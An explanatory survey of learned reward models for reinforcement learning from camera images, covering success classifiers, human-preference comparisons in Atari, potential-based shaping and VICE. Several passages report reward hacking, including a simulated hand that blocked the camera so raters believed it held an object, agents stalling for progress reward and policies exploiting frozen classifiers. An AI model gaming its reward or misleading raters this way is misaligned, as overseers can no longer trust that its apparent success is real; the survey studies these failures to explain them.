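# Learned reward models as the training signal for reinforcement learning from pixels

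## Why an agent that learns from pixels needs a learned reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In a board game or video game, the rules define the reward. A robot that sees through a camera usually has no predefined reward. Since about 2017, researchers have used a second neural network, the reward model, to provide one. It takes camera images as input and returns a number, which the agent uses as its reward.

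### The basic terms

Suppose a robot arm with one camera must open a kitchen drawer. Several times a second, the agent receives an observation, here a single image, and takes an action, such as a small movement of the gripper and a command to open or close the fingers. The policy is the network that maps observations to actions. An episode is one attempt, from the arm's starting position until the drawer is open or time runs out.

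The state is the complete situation, including how far the drawer has slid out, the angle of every joint, and the weight of the cutlery inside. An observation contains only part of the state, because the gripper may hide the handle from the camera and a still image does not show which way the drawer is moving.

The reward is a number that arrives at each step. In the simplest scheme the arm gets 1 at the moment the drawer is open and 0 at every other step. The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

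R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, opening the drawer 50 steps from now adds about 0.61 to the return, and opening it 100 steps from now adds about 0.37. A policy that opens the drawer sooner therefore has a higher return.

A value function estimates the expected return from a given situation. When the fingers have closed around the handle of a shut drawer, the reward is still 0, but the value is high because success is near. The reward defines the task, while the value function only predicts future reward. They are easy to confuse because both can be networks that turn an image into a number.

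### Atari had a score

Most successful applications of reinforcement learning to images once relied on hand-designed features. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) instead gave a network the last four screen frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The network estimated the expected return from each joystick action, and the agent mostly took the action with the highest estimate. With the same architecture and settings on seven games, the method beat all earlier approaches on six and a human expert on three. By 2020 a successor, Agent57, had passed the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark, according to Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020).

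This kind of training is end-to-end, meaning that one system learns to go from raw images to actions, with no separately built perception module. The deep network learns what on the screen matters, but the reward still has to come from elsewhere. Mnih and colleagues used the change in the game score, which the emulator reported exactly and at every step, with no extra work.

A kitchen does not provide a reward signal. One early solution was to specify the goal with an image. In *From Pixels to Torques*, Wahlström, Schön and Deisenroth (2015) gave their controller a target image and had it choose actions whose predicted outcome lay close to that image in a compressed feature space. This suits tasks in which one image fully describes success. One image does not fully describe an open drawer, because the lighting, the drawer's contents and the position of the arm can all vary.

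### The argument against writing the reward by hand

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, pointed out that a hand-written reward undoes much of the benefit of end-to-end learning. Learning from pixels is appealing because nobody has to build a perception module that locates, for example, a drawer. But if the only input is an image, giving a reward of 1 when the drawer is open requires somebody to write code that finds the drawer, measures how far it sticks out and compares the result with a threshold. This brings back the hand-built perception module. The policy depends on the code's output throughout training, and the code does not improve as the robot practises.

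Researchers usually get the reward from extra sensors. Singh and colleagues list earlier projects that put accelerometers on doors, followed fluids with thermal cameras and tracked objects with motion capture. Each new task needs new equipment, which a robot in an ordinary home doesn't have. A person could judge every image instead, but a typical run produces tens or even hundreds of thousands. Demonstrations are laborious to record, and they show the robot how to do the task, which it was supposed to discover by trial and error.

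People can easily recognise success when they see it. So Singh and colleagues collected images of successful outcomes and used them to train a success classifier, a reward model that estimates the probability that an image shows the task completed. With this reward, their robots learned from camera images to place books and drape cloth.

The argument shows that examples can replace hand design, not that a reward can work without perception, since a success classifier is itself a perception system. The argument is weaker in simulation, where the drawer's position is available to the millimetre. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) note in *Rewarding DINO* that detailed rewards for robot tasks usually depend on this kind of privileged information. It is also weaker for a laboratory that wants one skill on one drawer, which can attach a sensor to the drawer and remove it after training, because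 a finished policy needs no reward. The case for a learned reward is strongest for a robot that has to learn many tasks in places nobody has equipped for it.

### The loop between the two networks

Training with a reward model runs as a cycle:

1. The policy controls the arm for one or more episodes, and the program stores the images and actions in a replay buffer.
2. The reward model takes the stored images, often together with a sentence that names the task, and outputs rewards.
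3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with a high return become more likely.
4. Optionally, a person or another model labels some of the new images, and the program trains the reward model further on the enlarged set of labels.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) describes a version that includes the fourth step. The labels come from a vision-language model (VLM), a large pretrained model that takes images together with text. The algorithm draws random pairs of images from the robot's experience and asks the VLM which of the two is nearer the goal. It fits the reward model to the answers, then recomputes the rewards of everything in the buffer so that the policy doesn't train on a mixture of old and new rewards.

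Many systems skip the fourth step and keep the reward model frozen while the policy trains. *Event2Reward* (2026), for instance, adapts the reward model to the target task and then freezes it. A frozen model always gives the same image the same score, and nobody has to label anything while the robot runs. But a policy in training keeps moving the arm into new positions, and the model may misjudge images of positions unlike any in its training data. When it scores an image too high, the error does not average out, because step 3 makes the actions that led to that image more frequent.

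This causes reward hacking, in which the policy raises the reward model's score without doing what the designers wanted. Singh and colleagues found that a policy can reach images which a fixed classifier wrongly labels as successes, and that ruling this out in advance would require failure examples covering the entire range of possible situations. Hacked behaviour can also look normal. In one experiment in *CriticHack* (2026), the policy learned to open a drawer, but increasingly often it opened a different drawer from the one in the instruction. Updating the reward model during training lets people correct such errors as they appear, but it requires more labels and changes the reward while the policy is learning from it.

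Reward models also differ in how often they give a reward. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates outcome reward models, which signal success or failure, from process reward models, which give feedback along the way. A single judgment per episode is comparatively easy to get right, but it gives every failed episode the same reward, so an arm that has never opened the drawer learns nothing from nearly opening it. When the arm does succeed, the single reward doesn't show which of perhaps two hundred actions mattered. A reward at every step carries far more information, but there are also far more chances for it to be wrong. It is usually a progress score, an estimate of how far the task has advanced, often from 0 to 1.

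A success classifier can also provide a reward at every step. Singh and colleagues used the logarithm of the classifier's success probability for each image as the reward. A probability of 0.01 gives −4.6, 0.5 gives −0.7 and 1 gives 0, so the reward often rises smoothly as the arm nears the goal.

### What "staged" can mean

The alternative to end-to-end training is a staged design, in which engineers build or train parts of the system separately and then join them. Staged designs can be quite different from one another, depending on which part is built or trained separately.

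An encoder can first learn to compress images into short codes from which a decoder can redraw them, and the policy can then train on those codes. Mnih and colleagues contrasted their own method with earlier work of this type, arguing that end-to-end training may yield features that bear directly on the choice of action. Wahlström and colleagues found in their experience that features that redraw an image accurately may still be poor for predicting what happens next, so they trained the encoder and the prediction model jointly. The same problem could arise with the drawer, because a one-centimetre gap changes only a few pixels and hardly affects the quality of the redrawn picture, even though success at the task depends on it.

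A more recent approach is to freeze a large encoder pretrained on other images and train only a small network on top of it. Krack and colleagues built their reward model this way, with a frozen image encoder of 21 million parameters, a frozen text encoder and a small trainable head that outputs the score. The policies they trained with it took object positions from the simulator as input instead of images, so a reward computed from pixels does not imply that the policy uses pixels too.

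A teacher-student design trains two control policies in sequence. First, a teacher policy learns by trial and error in simulation, where it has access to the exact state and the simulator can compute the reward. An image-based student then learns to reproduce the teacher's actions. The student needs no reward because it only imitates.

Finally, designers can divide the reward among sub-tasks, such as reaching the handle, closing the fingers, and pulling. Tan and colleagues had people mark keyframes in recorded demonstrations to separate the sub-tasks, and gave each sub-task an equal share of the total progress, however long it lasted. The policy trained on such a reward can still be a single network that maps pixels to actions.

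### Paying for progress without paying for delay

Using a progress score directly as the reward at each step is a mistake, because it can reward an agent more for stalling near the goal than for reaching it. Suppose an episode ends when a drawer is fully open. One policy moves in a single step to a position that scores 0.9, then opens the drawer on the next step and scores 1.0, for a total of 1.9. Another policy moves to the same position and stays there for ten steps, scoring 0.9 each time, for a total of 9.0. Without discounting, staying yields nearly five times as much reward as opening the drawer. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which bonuses that recur at every step can favour longer episodes and late finishes.

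The problem is older than deep learning. Klassen's lecture slides on reward shaping (2016) quote Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 account of an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. The agent received a reward for approaching the goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles.

The cure is to charge for lost progress at the rate at which gained progress pays. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out the exact form. Let r be the original task reward and φ(s) any function that assigns a number, the potential, to each state s. When an action leads from s to s', the agent receives

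r' = r + γφ(s') − φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that, for any φ, a policy that is best under r' is also best under r. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy score highest. A progress score is a natural choice for φ.

The proof rests on cancellation. Each potential enters the sum once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, wrote out what remains for an episode of N steps:

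shaped return = original return + γᴺφ(end) − φ(start)

The potential at the end of an episode can influence the choice between policies, but the starting potential cannot, because it is the same whatever the agent does. Grześ gives an example with two end states, one with a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. For any γ above about 0.1, shaping makes the first end state the better one to reach. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when time runs out, fixes this.

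The totals below are for the drawer, with no discounting, a starting potential of 0 and a task reward of 1 for opening it.

| What the agent receives | Hover ten steps at 0.9 | Finish in two steps |
|---|---|---|
| The progress score at each step | 9.0 | 1.9 |
| Only the change in progress | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Task reward plus shaping, potential zero at the end | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Task reward alone | 0.0 | 1.0 |

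Rewarding the change in progress already removes the gain from hovering, but finishing then earns only slightly more than hovering, and that advantage can disappear when finishing is risky. Suppose the final tug opens the drawer half the time and otherwise jams it shut for good. From the 0.9 position, an agent rewarded only for changes would gain 0.1 or lose 0.9, an average of −0.4. Holding still earns 0, so the agent holds still. Under the full formula, the tug still averages −0.4, but holding still until time runs out earns −0.9 because the potential drops to zero at the end. The tug is therefore better by 0.5, the same advantage it has under the task reward alone.

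Tan and colleagues derive the general version of this problem. With discounting, an agent rewarded only with differences in progress in effect maximises the discounted sum of its progress scores, which favours staying in a safe, high-scoring state. On three real-robot tasks, their full system succeeded in 85.0% of trials on average, compared with 41.3% without the shaping formula. They report that the weaker agents went to "good-enough" states and stayed there.

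Shaping also suits a learned φ because a poor potential can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko rely on this to use small VLMs whose labels are often wrong. The guarantee holds even with updates to φ during training, but a finite training run may not find the best policy. The guarantee also assumes that φ depends on the true state. Krack and colleagues point out that an image shows only part of the state, so the theorem does not strictly apply to a camera-based potential, although two cameras usually had everything in view in their simulated scenes.

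The larger limitation is the task reward, r. Shaping preserves whatever r favours, and a robot without a sensor on the drawer needs another source for that reward. Tan and colleagues count a task as complete once their model's own progress estimate reaches 0.95. If the model gives that score to a drawer that is still shut, r is wrong, and shaping preserves the error.

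## Rewards learned from human comparisons in Atari games, 2017–2019

A person watching an agent can supply the task reward when no sensor can, but can't judge each of the millions of steps the agent needs to learn an Atari game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that human judgments on less than 1% of the agent's experience were enough for many tasks. They trained a network to predict these judgments and used it to provide the reward for the rest. OpenAI and DeepMind collaborated on the project.

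### From a choice between two clips to a reward

Three processes run at the same time. The policy plays the game and trains on the reward model's output. A program takes pairs of one- to two-second clips from the recorded play and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The reward model trains on these answers, and the policy receives each updated version of the model during its own training.

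Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people gave comparisons more consistently. In simulated robotics, reward models trained on comparisons also worked much better than those trained on each clip's exact total reward, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In Atari, neither kind was consistently better. In the robotics tests, getting the same result with single frames instead of clips would have taken far more comparisons. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on.

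The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of these numbers over the first and second clip. The model's predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Chess ratings rest on the same idea, in that the difference between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the stored comparisons:

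loss = −μ₁ ln P − μ₂ ln(1 − P)

The labels μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 if the person chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if the person chose the second, and ½ each for a tie. The program discards pairs that the person couldn't compare.

Suppose the reward model gives two Pong clips total rewards of 3.0 and 2.0. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is then P = e³/(e³ + e²) = 20.1/27.5 = 0.73. If the person chose the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the person chose the second, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training raises the rewards in the second clip and lowers those in the first. The labels don't identify which moment decided the choice, but over thousands of pairs, people choose clips in which the ball gets past the opponent more often than other clips, so the network learns to give those moments a high reward.

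Adding the same amount to every moment of both clips leaves P unchanged, so the model's outputs have no natural zero. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled them to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before using them to train the policy. They also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05. If someone gives the wrong answer about a pair whose sums differ by 10, this correction lowers the loss from 10 to 3, so a single mistake distorts the model much less.

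Three reward models were trained on different samples of the human answers, and people were then shown the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This was only a rough guide to which answers would be useful, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

The formula assumes that people judge a clip only by the total reward of what happens in it. The instructions asked raters to do this by choosing the clip in which better things happen and ignoring how the agent got there. *SP3O* (2026) questions the assumption because people may also care about where a clip ends. If the agent breaks the same number of bricks in two Breakout clips, a person may well prefer the one that doesn't end with the ball about to drop past the paddle. *SP3O* accounts for such judgments by including an estimate of future reward, and it trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting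 a reward model.

### Seven games with the score blacked out

Christiano and colleagues used the same seven Atari games that Mnih and colleagues had used in 2013. The reward model received the same four 84-by-84 frames as the policy. A black rectangle covered the score because the network could otherwise have read it. The agent also got no signal when a life or a game ended, because these signals reveal part of the task.

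The raters were contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm. They played each game for five minutes, then compared 5,500 pairs of clips from it, which took roughly five hours. At the US minimum wage, this labour cost about $36, compared with $25 for the computing. In separate runs, a program replaced the raters and always chose the clip with the higher true score, to show how the method performs without labelling errors. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences from the results with synthetic labels may be due to chance.

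With 3,300 synthetic labels, the agents matched or came close to an agent trained on the true score in Beam Rider and Pong. In Seaquest and Qbert they eventually got near that agent's level, but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a good deal but never reached it. Human labels usually did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels.

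In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, describes both Qbert and Breakout as outright failures. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the true score. The score rises when the car passes other cars, which an untrained agent almost never does by accident. The raters also preferred clips in which the car was catching up, so the agent could learn from their labels before it first passed another car.

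The method can also teach goals for which no score exists. After about 1,300 comparisons, an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Its networks used simulator measurements, not images. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

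Christiano and colleagues also tested whether the reward model needs new comparisons during training. They collected 5,000 synthetic labels at the start and none afterwards, and performance was poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. Leike and colleagues attribute the poor performance to a weakness of any frozen reward model, which can score situations too high when nobody has given feedback on them.

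### The hand in front of the camera

New comparisons correct a reward model that misjudges unfamiliar play, but they do not help when the model accurately predicts human judgments that are wrong. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand whose task was to grasp an object. The policy learned to block the camera's view of the object with the hand, which looked like a successful grasp on screen although the hand held nothing. Raters preferred these clips, so the reward model gave them a high reward. The policy needed no concept of deception, because trial and error produced a position that raters liked and training made it more frequent.

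The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that the raters could judge depth, and left the learning algorithm unchanged. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the single viewpoint. A reward learned from human judgments of images can be no more reliable than what people can see in those images, so more labels from the same viewpoint would have reinforced the mistake.

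### Demonstrations and comparisons together

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tried to fix two weaknesses of the 2017 method. Early in training, the agent acts almost at random, which gives people little worth comparing. Comparisons also provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of work.

To address this, they started with recordings of an expert player, between three and nine episodes per game. The policy first learned to imitate the expert. It then trained on the learned reward, while an extra term in its loss kept the estimated value of the expert's actions above that of other actions. In some runs, the program also generated labels automatically by pairing clips of the expert with clips of the early agent and marking the expert's clip as better.

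"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" (2018) combined human comparisons with expert demonstrations. It tested this method on nine games, including three in which random exploration makes almost no progress (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye). With about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine. Comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. It lowered performance only in Enduro, where the expert played rather badly.

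The table gives average scores with 6,800 synthetic comparisons plus the free labels, next to the same algorithm trained on the true score.

| Game | Best demonstration | Learned reward | True score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 19,844 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 79 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 803 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
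| Pong | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 99,450 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 101,120 | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on the learned reward scored higher than agents trained on the true score in two games and lower in seven. One reason is that a comparison records which clip is better but not by how much, so rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100. In Seaquest, for example, the player commands a submarine that must surface for air and to deliver rescued divers. Delivering the divers is worth far more than shooting enemies, but the agent never learned to surface.

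Ibarz and colleagues also hired human raters, whose labels gave better results than the synthetic ones only in Beam Rider and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Between 5% and 10% of the raters' answers were mistakes, which hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge but did little harm in most games. The raters also rewarded behavior they thought would help. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized deaths, which the score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they valued hitting the ball more than scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. The same tendency to reward partial progress had helped in Enduro.

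In the experiment that mattered most for later work, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent had a finished reward model from its first step, but it did not do significantly better than the original agent in any game. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the return according to the reward model kept rising while the game score collapsed.

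The reward hacking was partly due to timing. The learned rewards matched the true ones well over long stretches of play but only loosely over a second or two, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at the wrong moment. In the original runs, such behaviour soon appeared in the clips being compared, and the new labels trained the reward model not to reward it. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen, and concluded that feedback during training prevents it in Atari. However, most of that feedback came from a program with access to the true score. Human raters can't correct behaviour that fools them, such as a hand that only appears to be holding an object.

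### Learning from ranked bad play

The expert demonstrations in these experiments took skill to produce. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that learns from poor play instead. It starts with 12 recorded games ranked from worst to best and uses no further feedback. The ranking gives 66 pairs of games, and the reward model trains on them with the Bradley–Terry loss to predict a higher total reward for the better game in each pair.

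Sixty-six examples are too few to train a network on images, so Brown and colleagues cut about 6,000 pairs of excerpts from the recordings and gave each excerpt the rank of its game. The excerpts were 50 to 100 observations long. Many of these labels are wrong, since a bad game can contain a good passage. To limit these errors, they always took the better game's excerpt from the same point as the worse game's excerpt or later. This choice also favours a reward that grows as the game advances.

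T-REX can outperform the demonstrator because it looks for a reward that explains why one game was better than another. For example, if the player breaks 5, 15 and 30 bricks in three games of Breakout, a reward for each broken brick explains the order, and it keeps increasing after the thirtieth brick. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are close to the best possible play, so an agent trained on that reward ends up playing like the demonstrator. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward under T-REX had no aliens left, which no demonstration had achieved.

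The first set of T-REX scores below used recordings ranked by their true score. For the second set, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared the recordings in pairs, and the most common of six answers decided each comparison.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Human answers that were correct | T-REX, human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
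| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games with true rankings, and in five with human rankings. But the demonstrations were weak because they came from partly trained agents. Those that Ibarz and colleagues used were on average 38 times better. T-REX scored higher than the combined method of 2018 in Breakout, Qbert and Seaquest, and lower in the other four games on which both were tested.

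The scores are also a weaker measure of the reward model than they seem. In Qbert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, but the agent did well by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. In Pong, the reward model learned to give high reward to long games without a clear winner, much like the endless volleys of 2017. T-REX could not correct this because it never updates its reward model while the policy trains. It scored zero in Hero, and also in Montezuma's Revenge when Brown and colleagues tried it with recordings of human beginners. Frozen reward models had failed in both games the year before.

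### Fewer labels, and the step to images

Agents trained on the true score soon surpassed all these results, so the Atari numbers are now of historical interest. The number of human labels needed remained a problem, since several thousand comparisons per task is too many to collect for most robots.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, made two changes. Before people compare any clips, the agent explores and is rewarded for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The first clips then show varied behaviour, which is easier to compare than random movement. The program also recomputes all stored rewards whenever the reward model changes. On three simulated locomotion tasks, PEBBLE needed 1,400 comparisons to match an agent trained on the true reward. The 2017 method, rebuilt with a newer learning algorithm, did not match that same algorithm trained on the true reward on these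 tasks, even with up to 2,100 comparisons.

Lee and colleagues found that a simulated walker could earn the maximum reward under a hand-written reward function while using only one leg. Training it with a reward learned from 200 human comparisons produced a natural two-legged gait. These experiments used simulator states, not images.

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) further reduced the number of labels needed by having the reward model label some pairs itself. It keeps such a label only if the model's predicted probability is above 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks. It also cuts slightly shorter clips from labelled ones and keeps the original label, assuming that a person would still make the same choice. With a few hundred comparisons, *SURF* reached almost 100% success on a simulated manipulation task, compared with about 50% for *PEBBLE*. It also outperformed *PEBBLE* when extended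 to agents that see 84-by-84 colour images. A program that makes no mistakes supplied the original labels, so the tests don't show how well the method works when the reward model learns from human mistakes before labelling pairs itself.

Ibarz and colleagues tried similar shortcuts in 2018 with little success. Image layers pretrained on photographs helped slightly in a few games, and learning from unlabelled frames hardly helped at all. Much larger pretrained networks have since made both ideas more practical. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) introduces a method for choosing informative comparisons. The computation it requires grows with the cube of the input size, which rules out raw pixels, but using the compact output of a pretrained image network as input made the method usable for camera tasks.

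*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a handful of human labels to unlabelled pairs that a pretrained video model represents similarly. The tests included a real robot. Bias in the video model can pass into the reward and then into the policy.

### Comparisons for camera-based agents in 2025 and 2026

People now make a shrinking share of the comparisons. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) still describes human labelling as the main obstacle for robots. It replaces human answers with a measure of how far each of the robot's own attempts gets relative to a few expert demonstrations. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) takes its first labels from a network that measures how well an image fits the task description,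 and sends only selected pairs to a more reliable judge. Müller and Kudenko use a vision-language model to make the comparisons, and Robometer, a general reward model for robots, includes comparisons in its training.

Giving the reward model less to learn also saves labels. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts with a simple hand-written reward and uses comparisons only to learn a correction to it. In the camera-based version, the hand-written reward can use the robot's joint readings, so nobody has to write code to interpret the images.

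In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) worked with a simulated racing car whose only input is images. A user first drives for a few minutes in a learned simulator, where crashes do no harm, then compares clips of that driving and gives a reason for each choice. The preferred clip's label can be 1 if the rejected clip was unsafe, or 0.75 if that clip was merely worse.

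Graded labels partly restore the information about the size of a preference that plain comparisons lack. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.75 corresponds to a difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, between the two summed rewards, whereas a label of 1 pushes them as far apart as training allows. Kazantzidis and colleagues use the finished reward model to plan the car's actions without training a policy on it. In their experiments with real users, the reasons users gave for their preferences could make the driving considerably safer, but sometimes worsened performance or other aspects of safety.

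## Success classifiers as rewards for robots with cameras, 2018–2024

Comparing clips suits goals that people recognise but can't easily define, such as a graceful backflip. Many robot tasks have simpler goals that are either met or not, such as putting a mug on a coaster. For these, a person can give the reward model pictures of the completed task instead of comparing thousands of clips. Sergey Levine's group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed much of this approach, first with classifiers that kept learning while the policy trained and later with classifiers that stayed fixed.

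### From a probability to a reward

Engineers train a success classifier to tell images of the completed task from images of failures. The reward for a new image is the natural logarithm of the success probability that the classifier predicts:

r = ln p(success | image)

When the reward is the natural logarithm of the classifier's success probability p, an image with p = 0.9 earns −0.11, one with p = 0.5 earns −0.69, and one with p = 0.01 earns −4.61. Doubling the probability always adds 0.69, whether it rises from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.5 to 1. An arm still far from the goal can therefore gain a lot from a small improvement, which helps early in training. But the yes-or-no training labels don't rank failures by how close they are to success, so the difference between 0.01 and 0.02 may come from an irrelevant detail such as a shadow.

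The reward is never above zero, and it is negative at every step where the classifier's output is below 1. An agent that hovers at 0.9 for ten steps receives a total of about −1.05, whereas it received 9.0 when the reward was the raw progress score.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) showed that an agent maximising the sum of these logarithms maximises the probability that every step counts as a success, because the sum is the logarithm of the product of the step probabilities. That aim suits balancing on a unicycle, but putting a mug on a coaster only requires succeeding once, and the two aims can favour different plans. Suppose a cautious plan gives success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 on two successive steps, while a bold plan gives 0.1 and then 0.9. The cautious plan is more likely to succeed on both steps (0.36 against 0.09), but the bold plan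 is more likely to succeed at least once (0.91 against 0.84).

Fu and colleagues derived a training rule for each aim and tried both on a simulated arm that throws a block at a target. The block's average distance from the target was about the same under both rules. Its closest approach was 0.25 under the "at least once" rule and 0.36 under the "every step" rule, but results varied by about 0.2 across only five runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

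### How a policy fools a fixed classifier

Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, describes a policy that exploited a frozen classifier. A robot was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. Instead, it moved its arm in a peculiar way, and the classifier reported a success probability of 1.0 although the object was not on the marker. The classifier's training set contained no failures of this kind.

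A policy can exploit even a very accurate success classifier. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts one image in ten thousand, which would be an excellent error rate for sorting photographs. A policy that takes fifty thousand steps in training would encounter about five such images by chance, and training would then lead it back to them. False rejections do less damage, because they only make the policy avoid some good outcomes.

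### The policy's own images as failures

Fu and colleagues' remedy, VICE (variational inverse control with events), keeps training the classifier as the policy learns. The user provides only images of success. The policy runs for a while, and the program labels all the resulting images as failures. The classifier trains to separate these images from the user's, the policy trains on the updated reward, and the cycle repeats. If the policy finds an arm position that the classifier wrongly scores as success, the next round adds many images of that position to the failures and none to the successes. The score for that position falls, and the policy has to change its behavior.

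VICE labels the policy's images as failures even when the policy succeeds. The method can still work because successes score higher than images unlike any the user provided. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of images from the user and the policy, an ideal classifier's score for a given kind of image is a/(a + b), where a is that kind's share of the user's images and b is its share of the policy's. Suppose all the user's images show a mug on a coaster. If 10% of the policy's images also show this, those images score 1/1.1 = 0.91. If all of them do, they score 0.5. An image of an arm position that never appears in the user's images scores 0, however often the policy visits that position.

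VICE also separates the policy's habits from what the classifier learns about success. Its classifier, called a discriminator, has a fixed form:

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a|s))

D is the estimated probability that a state s and action a came from the success examples rather than from the policy. The program already knows π(a|s), the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. Only p(s, a), which measures how typical the pair is of success, has to be learned. The reward is then

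ln D − ln(1 − D) = ln p(s, a) − ln π(a|s)

Suppose p is 0.4 for a good action that the policy rarely takes, with π = 0.1. Then D = 0.8 and the reward is ln 4 = 1.39. When the policy has learned to take this action more often and π reaches 0.4, D falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0, but p, the learned description of success, is still 0.4. The reward falls only because the second term, −ln π, shrinks. That term rewards the policy for trying actions it seldom takes.

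Fu and colleagues first tested VICE in simulation. A point had to cross a maze, a four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a spot 3 metres away, and an arm had to push a cylinder to a target. The maze and pushing agents saw 64-by-64 colour images, while the ant received its joint angles and position. VICE was compared with a fixed classifier whose failure examples came from a policy acting at random, and with an agent that received a reward of 1 whenever it was actually in the goal region. The numbers are final distances to the goal under the "every step" rule, averaged over five runs.

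| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant hardly got closer to its goal. Surprisingly, VICE did better on the two harder tasks than training with the true success signal. The true signal is 0 until the agent reaches the goal region, whereas the learned score changes before then. On the pushing task, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward based on the exact positions of the arm and the cylinder.

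VICE, however, needs 500 success examples for the ant, 1,000 for the maze and 10,000 for pushing. Collecting 10,000 photographs of a finished task is almost as much work as writing a reward function. According to slides for a reinforcement learning course at Stanford, VICE's kind of adversarial training, in which two networks learn against each other, can also be unstable, although techniques from image generation reduce the problem.

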